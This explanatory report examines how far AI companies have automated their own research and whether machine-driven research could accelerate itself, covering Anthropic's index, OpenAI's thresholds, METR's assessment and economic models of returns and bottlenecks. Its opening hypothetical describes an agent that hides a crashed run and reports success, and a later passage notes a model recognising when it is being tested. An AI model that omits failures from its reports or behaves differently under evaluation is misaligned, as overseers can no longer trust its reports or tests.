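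Suppose an agent tests the long-division method from the beginning of this section, and one of its two training runs crashes halfway. It restarts the run with slightly different settings, gets a good result and describes the method as a success. Every number in its report may be correct, but a reader who doesn't know about the crash can't tell that the changed settings might explain the improvement. A person would have to read the agent's records to find out, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

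### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's threshold

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, attempts to express in a single figure how far the company has automated its own AI research. It grades the work by how independently Claude, Anthropic's AI model, carries it out. At the level labeled AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that work at this level made up under 1 percent of the total in February and 26 percent in August.

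Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model that reads a project's record may see pages of planning by Claude but miss an unrecorded conversation in which two people decided what to do, and so credit Claude with a decision that Claude only wrote down. If this error were equally common in February and August, the level would be too high but the rise would still be informative. But researchers changed how they worked with Claude over those months, so the error may have grown too. People could measure the error by rating a random sample of the same projects. OpenAI's success rates have a similar weakness because an AI classifier estimated them.

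"Leads" also doesn't specify what Claude is leading. Claude could run a month-long investigation from start to finish after a person picked the subject, much as a doctoral student can lead a project inside a professor's programme. The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

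OpenAI uses thresholds instead of a percentage. Its policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safeguards fall behind. *OpenAI framework* (Buntz, 2025) describes two levels in the April 2025 version. A model reaches "High" if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" requires fully automated AI research. In November 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol, met the High threshold. Astra was the first model it had released that did.

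Mowshowitz lists the five tests that OpenAI used:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has it identify the cause.
- KernelGen 1P tests whether the model can write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
- NanoGPT tests whether it can shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
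- PostTrainBench Lite tests whether it can improve a trained model on a particular task within a fixed budget of time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised has it train a model on data from machine learning competitions, then compares its predictions with those of reference solutions.

Mowshowitz singled out the NanoGPT result as a huge jump. He thought the five tests were too few to give a full picture, but sufficient when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. All five start from a problem someone else has chosen, and most have a score to improve. This makes them suitable for judging the High threshold, which describes an assistant. They would be a weak basis for judging the Critical threshold, which describes an automated researcher, because such a researcher would also have to find problems worth solving. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor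 of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in actual use.

In a small survey with a question closer to the wording of the threshold, OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Twenty-seven chose the newest model. This is strong evidence that they find it useful, although they may prefer it for being instantly available at any hour as well as for the quality of its work.

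### Research outside AI

Experiments in biology and chemistry, unlike those in AI research, require someone to handle cells, powders and solvents, and they may take weeks however quickly the results are analysed. An AI system can still propose hypotheses, read the literature and interpret data. In a report on AI as a scientific collaborator, OpenAI (2026) said that more researchers were using its models in these ways and that science might be entering "a new acceleration phase". OpenAI sells the models, and it describes growth in their use, which can rise well before discoveries do.

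An older test suggests that open-ended research is harder for machines than well-defined problems. In December 2025, OpenAI tested its GPT-5.2 model on FrontierScience, a set of over 700 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The model scored 77 percent on olympiad-style problems and 25 percent on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* (2025). Several more capable models have followed, so these scores are out of date. Yi and Gosai found a similar gap between well-defined and open-ended work in AI research a year later.

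Automated laboratories also do physical research work. In the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software chooses the recipes and revises them after a failure. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

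Other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis had misread some of the measurements. In many other cases, the software had predicted a new compound with its atoms in a regular order, but the product was probably a known compound in which some of the atoms are randomly mixed. The robots had worked quickly and without a break, but the system was weak at drawing correct conclusions from finished experiments, the same weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI research.

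Credit for a discovery can be as hard to establish as its correctness. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

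If the group is right, people had found the subject and learned a good deal about it before Claude became involved, though Claude might still have noticed something they had missed. Judging how much Claude added would require a record of what the scientists already knew, what they typed into Claude and what it replied. Without that record, "helped discover" could mean anything from tidying up a paper to supplying the decisive idea. The problem is smaller in mathematics, where a computer can check a suitably written proof whoever wrote it, but the check does not show who had the idea.

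### Tasks done and progress caused

The share of tasks that agents do can differ greatly from their share of progress, which depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose a team used to run 100 experiments a month and now runs 1,000, of which agents handle 900. Agents do 90 percent of the experiments, but if the team had always run its 100 most promising ideas first, the other 900 may add little. On the other hand, a single suggestion from an agent, like the change that made the pre-training idea work, could be a thousandth of the tasks and a large part of the month's progress.

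The most quoted figures are shares of activity, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude writes over 80 percent of the code the company adds to its software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of the code became the constraint as a result. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its compute had grown as well. In October, each researcher's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. The median researcher's agents cost about 2,400 dollars a day at list prices. Agent hours are not equivalent to human hours, since an agent can spend eight hours on an approach that an experienced engineer would have rejected in five minutes.

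In another survey, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its compute. If output is proportional to the number of people, 60 percent of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical. It is also probably too high, since a team that loses 40 percent of its people usually drops the least important work first and so loses less than 40 percent of its output.

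Self-reported estimates at Anthropic are much higher. Staff who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). These figures come from informal polls and interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two estimates could be compatible. Staff may count work they would not have done by hand, such as a polished chart for every minor experiment, and a twelvefold gain on one part of the job can leave the slower parts unchanged.

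METR also tentatively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This share applies only to the added progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, which is 40 percent of the progress Anthropic now makes. On this estimate, the other 60 percent would have happened anyway through human effort, more compute and whatever help AI was already giving before the acceleration began. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster, and said it was hard to tell exactly how large the speed-up was.

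## Would research done by machines speed itself up?

The delegation scenario requires each round of research to make the next one faster still, so a single doubling of a laboratory's speed is not enough. Better machines get through more research in a month, but each further improvement usually takes more research than the last, since researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress speeds up if the machines' research speed grows faster than the amount of research each improvement takes, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

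### The simplest model

Let S be the machines' performance, the amount of research they can do in a month on a fixed set of computers, and let I be the total research that has gone into improving them so far. A common assumption is that S = I^r. The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times performance doubles when total research doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling total research quadruples performance. Once machines do all the research, total research grows at a rate proportional to their performance, so I′ = kS for some constant k.

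S doubles each time the total I grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the machines work twice as fast as during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First six doublings, in months | Total for all six | Limit |
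|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 36 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6, 6.7 | 55 months | 110 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 72 months | none |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4, 53 | 172 months | none |

When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the model puts infinitely many of them before a definite date. For r = 2, their lengths add up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. For r = 1.2, the total is about 110 months. When r is 0.7, the machines go on improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and the sixth takes about 53 months.

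This is the growth law X′ = gX^φ again, with φ = 2 − 1/r, so the dividing line φ = 1 falls at r = 1. Yudkowsky's example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is an extreme case because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which corresponds to an infinitely large r.

The model fails at the point where its results become infinite. For r = 2, the fifth doubling starts after about 31 months and takes three months, roughly as long as one full training run takes today. For r = 1.2, the model reaches that pace after almost seven years, when the machines are already 4,096 times as productive as at the start. In both cases, every prediction from then on depends on somebody finding a way to train, test and install a new system faster than anyone can now, but the equations don't include training runs.

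The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this objection precise. He defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory always needs three months to produce a new generation, and successive generations multiply performance by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, performance is 1,024 times what it was.

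A finite runaway could still be enormous, so Ord's result makes little difference to people living through the first ten doublings. It does matter for a singularity in Hutter's sense, infinite progress in finite time, because Ord's result implies that this requires a generation time near zero as well as an r above 1.

### Estimates of r

In principle, r is easy to estimate. If research effort grows by a steady percentage every year, total research eventually grows at the same rate, so r is the growth rate of performance divided by that of effort. For example, if software becomes three times as efficient each year while research effort doubles, performance doubles 1.58 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.58.

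Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought published in 2025. They measured performance by pretraining efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to train an AI system to a given standard. This measure leaves out progress in post-training. It is also only a stand-in for the quantity in the theoretical model, which is how efficiently AI researchers run. A laboratory with a fixed set of computers can run more of these researchers when each needs less compute, but an AI system that takes little compute to train doesn't always take little to run.

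Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were very wide and fell on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill also found serious problems with the data, because nobody has good measures of how much research was done or how much progress it produced.

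*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a later estimate, based mostly on the compute used to run models. Its preferred measure is the fall in the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Researchers inferred this fall from the prices of downloadable models, after removing the effect of better hardware, and it implies that efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year. Because this evidence covers few models over a short period, the paper pools it with three measures of training efficiency, which gives 2.5-fold a year. Research inputs, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, grew about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting r is 1.07, or 1.36 with the preferred measure alone.

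The value of r can be above or below 1, depending on the data used. The table below combines published estimates of efficiency growth, collected by Cunningham and colleagues (introduced later), with two measures of research effort: the staff growth just mentioned, and growth in the total number of AI chips, which is about 3.3 times a year. The values of r were calculated for this comparison.

| What the efficiency estimate covers | Gain per year | r if effort grew like staff | r if effort grew like chips |
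|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| All of AI development | 3.5 times | 1.46 | 1.05 |
| All of AI development, a higher estimate | 10 times | 2.68 | 1.93 |

Research effort is probably best measured by a mixture of staff and chips. Researchers' salaries are, by one estimate, about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff growth is weighted at one third and chip growth at two thirds, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 1.01, almost exactly at the threshold of 1.

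The model is sensitive to small errors in r. If the first doubling takes 12 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after a little over three years with an r of 1.9, but after about twenty years with an r of 1.07. Although both values are above 1, the faster acceleration would overwhelm a government within a single term of office, while a government would have a generation to prepare for the slower one.

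### The case for acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) that preliminary evidence suggests a radical acceleration of AI progress is possible. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, so their claim doesn't require progress to become infinitely fast.

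The argument starts with the size of the workforce. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's. The automated researchers would then make their successors more efficient, so the same computers could run more of them. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

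Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback is not new. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. But a chip design program speeds up only part of an engineer's work. AI systems can take over a growing share of the research from people, so each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process than the last.

Chan and colleagues argue that large gains are plausible by considering the reverse case. Progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many AI researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so having many more of them, or much faster ones, should speed it up. But the two cases are less symmetrical than this suggests, because companies already assign their researchers to the most promising projects they know of. An extra million would start with worse projects and would often duplicate each other's work, which Chan and colleagues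 count among the causes of diminishing returns. An estimate of r from past growth includes some of this duplication, but it may not capture the effect of increasing research staff a thousandfold in a short time, which no AI company has ever done.

Their main evidence on diminishing returns is Ho and Whitfill's work, from which they take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

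The simple model gives this result only if progress is already fast at the moment of full automation. For progress to speed up tenfold in 18 months, the machines' first doubling would have to take about 5.6 months if r is 1.9, or 2.2 months if r is 1.2. A first doubling that short is conceivable, because replacing thousands of people with millions of machines could make progress much faster than it is now. The forecast therefore depends on the size of this initial jump as well as on r, and there is even less evidence about the jump than about r.

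Chan and colleagues list other possible obstacles, such as a shortage of compute for experiments and tasks that machines can't do. They consider the evidence on these obstacles mixed or indirect. They say automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

Hinton's and Bengio's involvement shows that the prospect has serious scientific support, but the paper adds little independent evidence about r. Eth and Davidson are among its authors, and the central estimates come from data that Ho and Whitfill themselves call very imperfect. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when people believe their products will soon transform research. But the recommendations include mandatory reporting and possible limits on how fast capabilities may grow, so they do not simply serve those companies.

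### How strong is the feedback now?

The value of r matters most after machines have taken over all the research. Before then, whether the feedback can sustain itself also depends on how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

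Their basic loop has two links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Economists measure the strength of such a link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. If capabilities rise by 0.5 percent when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, the elasticity is 0.5. The acceleration sustains itself when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

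1. the return to research, which is r;
2. the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capabilities, or how much more effective research becomes when AI gets better;
3. the elasticity of AI capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency.

In the simplest model, machines do all the research and doubling their performance doubles the research done, so the second and third numbers are both 1 and only r remains. While people still do much of the work, the second number is probably well below 1. Chan and colleagues can therefore be right that r exceeds 1 even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

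The return to research, r, combines two effects. In a version of the model that economists often use, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is L^λ × A^(−β), where L is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is positive, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to find. The return r is λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so research can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of machine researchers grows fast enough. With a constant number of human researchers, progress would slow down at the same values.

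Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated from the gains AI engineers report that the actual increase per point had been about 9 percent since coding agents came into use.

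The strength of the loop is the ratio of the two figures, about 0.6. Suppose a laboratory gains one point on the index by hiring more people. The better AI then helps researchers gain another 0.6 of a point, which leads to a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. If each point led to another full point, the total would grow without limit.

A loop below the threshold can therefore still speed up progress a great deal. If staff and computing power keep growing steadily, a loop of strength 0.6 eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback. But if the outside growth stops, progress slows.

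The 9 percent figure is doubtful. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the highest score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At 9 percent a point, research productivity would more than triple every year. The generous estimate drawn from OpenAI's staff survey was a total gain of only about 1.7 times. Even if all of that gain had come in a single year of 14 points, it would amount to 3.9 percent a point and a loop strength of about a quarter. Surveys at Anthropic gave much higher numbers, so the estimate depends heavily on who is surveyed and how.

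Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any particular obstacle overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper finds ample evidence that the productivity gain per point has been rising, so an average taken since coding agents arrived would understate the gain from the newest ones.

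### Acceleration in AI and in everything else

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might remain confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with work across the economy. An AI system can try a change to a training program, measure the result and learn from it within hours, but it can't learn to run a hospital that quickly.

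AI research could also accelerate for a while and then slow down again. Suppose machines become very good at making programs use chips efficiently, but no better at inventing new kinds of model. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up until the machines had achieved that gain, then fall back to the pace at which new kinds of model are invented. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely, since AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

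Other fields can benefit from improvements in AI even without an r above 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that agriculture and chip making have needed ever more research to keep up a steady rate of progress. Suppose r is 0.5 in drug research, but improvements in AI cause the amount of drug research done by machines to double every year. The performance of drug research then doubles every two years. It would slow down if it relied only on its own feedback, but it can keep up this pace as long as AI keeps improving this fast. This matters for the delegation scenario, in which people hand over many fields that might not accelerate by themselves.

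The money that AI earns can strengthen the loop further, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the research loop, so the total can pass 1 even if algorithms alone would not. They consider it obvious that this economic feedback already happens at individual companies, but they expect it to be slower across the whole economy, since people have to build data centres and power stations first.

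### A sceptic's calculation

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) agrees that AI helps to improve itself but doubts that even fully autonomous research would lead to an explosion. He calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used above, that puts the loop's strength between 0.1 and 0.2, so an outside gain of one point would eventually produce 1.1 to 1.25 points in total.

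Naam's chart of the loop refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. By their figures, the loop would need to become stronger, but by less than a factor of two. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which numbers to use. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's data about its own research, in which he finds little sign that impressive gains in agents' abilities lead to equally large gains in progress. This is consistent with the distinction between how many tasks agents complete and how much progress they cause.

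Naam also argues that progress gets harder, and that maintaining the same pace takes exponentially more resources. AI companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips even faster, yet progress on Epoch's index has been roughly linear. If companies can't keep increasing their staff and compute at that rate, they may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. Progress would then not accelerate, even though machines did more of the research each year.

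*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the AI newsletter Interconnects, takes a similar view. It accepts that models will become central to their own development, but predicts that friction will grow with the number of agents, because more of them will repeat each other's work, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. This is a judgement about complex systems, and the essay does not estimate how much is lost with each extra agent.

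The main weakness of Naam's calculation is that the strength of the loop can change. Data from years when people did most of the research can't show how strong it will be when they do very little. Suppose a project has ten equally long steps in sequence, and machines make nine of them practically instantaneous. The project becomes ten times as fast, but further improvements to those nine steps hardly help. If machines then take over the tenth step, every improvement speeds up the whole project. The feedback might therefore look weak until shortly before it became strong. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be doing so too.

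### Measured progress

Epoch's index gives little support to the idea of runaway progress by 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its September 2026 figure was 14 points a year. OpenAI's best models went from 150 points in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress had sped up once and then continued at a steady rate while agents took over a growing share of the work.

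How much this counts against future acceleration depends on what we would expect to see. If each doubling of performance adds about the same number of points, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line on the index. In the simple model's worked case with r = 2, the second doubling is 41 percent faster than the first, so an index that started out rising at 14 points a year would then rise at nearly 20, a change Epoch would have noticed. With r = 1.2, it would rise at about 16 points a year, which is within the spread of the readings just given. The index can therefore rule out a strong acceleration so far, but not a weak one.

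The index also lags behind the research, because a model released in September contains ideas that people and agents worked on months earlier. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose steeply between February and August 2026, too late to have much effect on models released by September. The companies' staff and computing power were also growing throughout, so even a steep rise in the index would not have shown that the loop could sustain itself.

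METR's October estimates for Anthropic are that the pace of progress doubled and that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. Without AI's share of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.67 times as fast. A loop of strength 0.4 would have this effect once the pace had settled. That strength is between Naam's range and the 0.6 of Cunningham and colleagues. The true figure could be higher, because AI already gave some help at the old pace, or lower, because METR's estimate is tentative.

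Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress is a sustained doubling of its pace. In September 2026, the company reported that it had not found such a doubling. In early November, it said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it may "imminently" meet that threshold. This is compatible with METR's estimate, since a pace that has only recently reached about twice the old one may not yet count as sustained.

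The word "imminently" is weaker evidence than a measurement, because companies have reasons to mention possibilities early. A company that leaves a foreseeable development out of its prospectus risks being sued by investors. The company may also attract investors by appearing close to a breakthrough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that "closing the loop" of recursive self-improvement was the core of Anthropic's business plan. According to him, the company claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop.

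Progress could also cross the threshold without a self-sustaining acceleration, because a loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress and then raises it no further. A sustained doubling also differs from recursive self-improvement in the strict sense that Anthropic used in June, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. The company wrote then that "we are not there yet" and that such self-improvement was not inevitable.

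A direct test would be to keep a laboratory's staff and computing power constant for a year or two and see whether its progress still sped up. Companies competing with each other have little reason to try this. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems for research, although that is the closest measure of the size of the automated workforce.

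## What could keep research from speeding up?

A bottleneck is a step that nobody can skip or replace, so it limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines learn to do 90 days of the work 100 times faster. The other ten days of work take as long as before and can't start until the rest is done. The project now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, so it runs about nine times faster. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

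Once the machines work 100 times as fast as they originally did, further gains hardly matter. Doubling their original speed made the project 82 percent faster, but going from 100 to 200 times that speed makes it only 4 percent faster. A feedback loop that runs through such a project therefore gets weaker as the machines improve. With machines at 100 times their original speed, cutting the slow part from ten days to five would bring the total down to 5.9 days. Speeding up only the other 90 percent could not bring the total below ten days, even with infinitely fast machines.

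### How easily one input replaces another

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to whole economies, building on the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Productivity rises quickly in farming and manufacturing, so their share of the economy shrinks, while the share of slower sectors, perhaps including many services, grows. Growth then depends more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what people do well.

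The cost of physical trials can also limit how much a laboratory gains from cheaper analysis. Suppose each result requires 50 dollars of analysis and 50 dollars of trials. If analysis becomes ten times cheaper, a result costs 55 dollars, and trials account for 91 percent of that. Making analysis ten times cheaper again lowers the cost only to 50.50 dollars.

Aghion and his two co-authors worked out conditions under which automation could produce explosive growth. One of them, Charles Jones, later called the slow steps "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up American growth, which has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s but has not made its owner 100 million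 times as productive.

Whether a slow step delays the whole research process depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If researchers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, laboratories use about 20 percent more compute per researcher when the elasticity is 2, but only about 5 percent more when it is 0.5.

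If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of one caps output no matter how much of the other a firm adds. At exactly 1, there is no cap, but doubling only one input less than doubles output.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard economic formula to AI research:

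Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour, and α is the weight of compute, which Forethought sets at one half. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If compute stays at its present level and ρ is negative, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. For ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace. The table gives Forethought's ceilings and, between them, values calculated from the same formula.

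| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 times | about 250,000 times | none |

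Chan and colleagues imagine millions of machine researchers in place of thousands of human ones, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in labour. Depending on the elasticity, this increase could double the pace of progress or multiply it by hundreds.

Critics at Epoch AI took an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which would limit research to about six times its current pace. Forethought replies that factory data are a poor guide. The ratio of labour to equipment in those data varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it a millionfold. The data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, economists find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms redesign production around whichever input has become plentiful.

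These are good reasons to distrust 0.7 as a figure for AI research, but they don't establish a higher one. Forethought's preferred range, from 0.83 to 1, rests largely on its author's conversations with AI researchers and his judgement that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. The ceiling also depends on the equal weights. If companies buy their inputs efficiently, the weight of compute should match its share of research spending. If salaries make up about a third of that spending, compute gets a weight of two thirds, and the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 7.6.

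### Compute for experiments

AI researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work, so they train models to find out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Machine researchers make the shortage worse in one respect, because they run on the same kind of chips as the experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal use of coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't keep growing this fast for long without crowding out the experiments the agents are supposed to run.

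Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well cognitive labour can replace compute in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations across the four companies. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and they examined how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response.

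The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58 when measured using raw compute, so the two appeared to be strong substitutes. It was −0.10 when measured using the number of experiments close in size to the best models. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

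The two versions disagree because the largest models grew so quickly. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes ten times as big. An experiment at 1 percent of the size of the largest run then costs five times as much. If we count raw compute, the companies bought far more as it became cheaper, but if we count experiments, they kept paying for them as they became more expensive, presumably because their staff could not do without them.

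Research can accelerate without more compute if the elasticity is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, a software explosion requires progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is secure. The raw-compute figure falls to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices differently, which would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. The experiment-based figure stays well below 1 in all their checks, but it depends on a crude assumption. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.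 If the true ratio changed over the decade, the result could be badly wrong. In their paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive and suggest a better test, in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute.

The usual reply to the compute objection is that researchers can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. Forethought offers some historical evidence for this. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. However, the number of AI researchers also grew rapidly, which could have hidden a slowdown.

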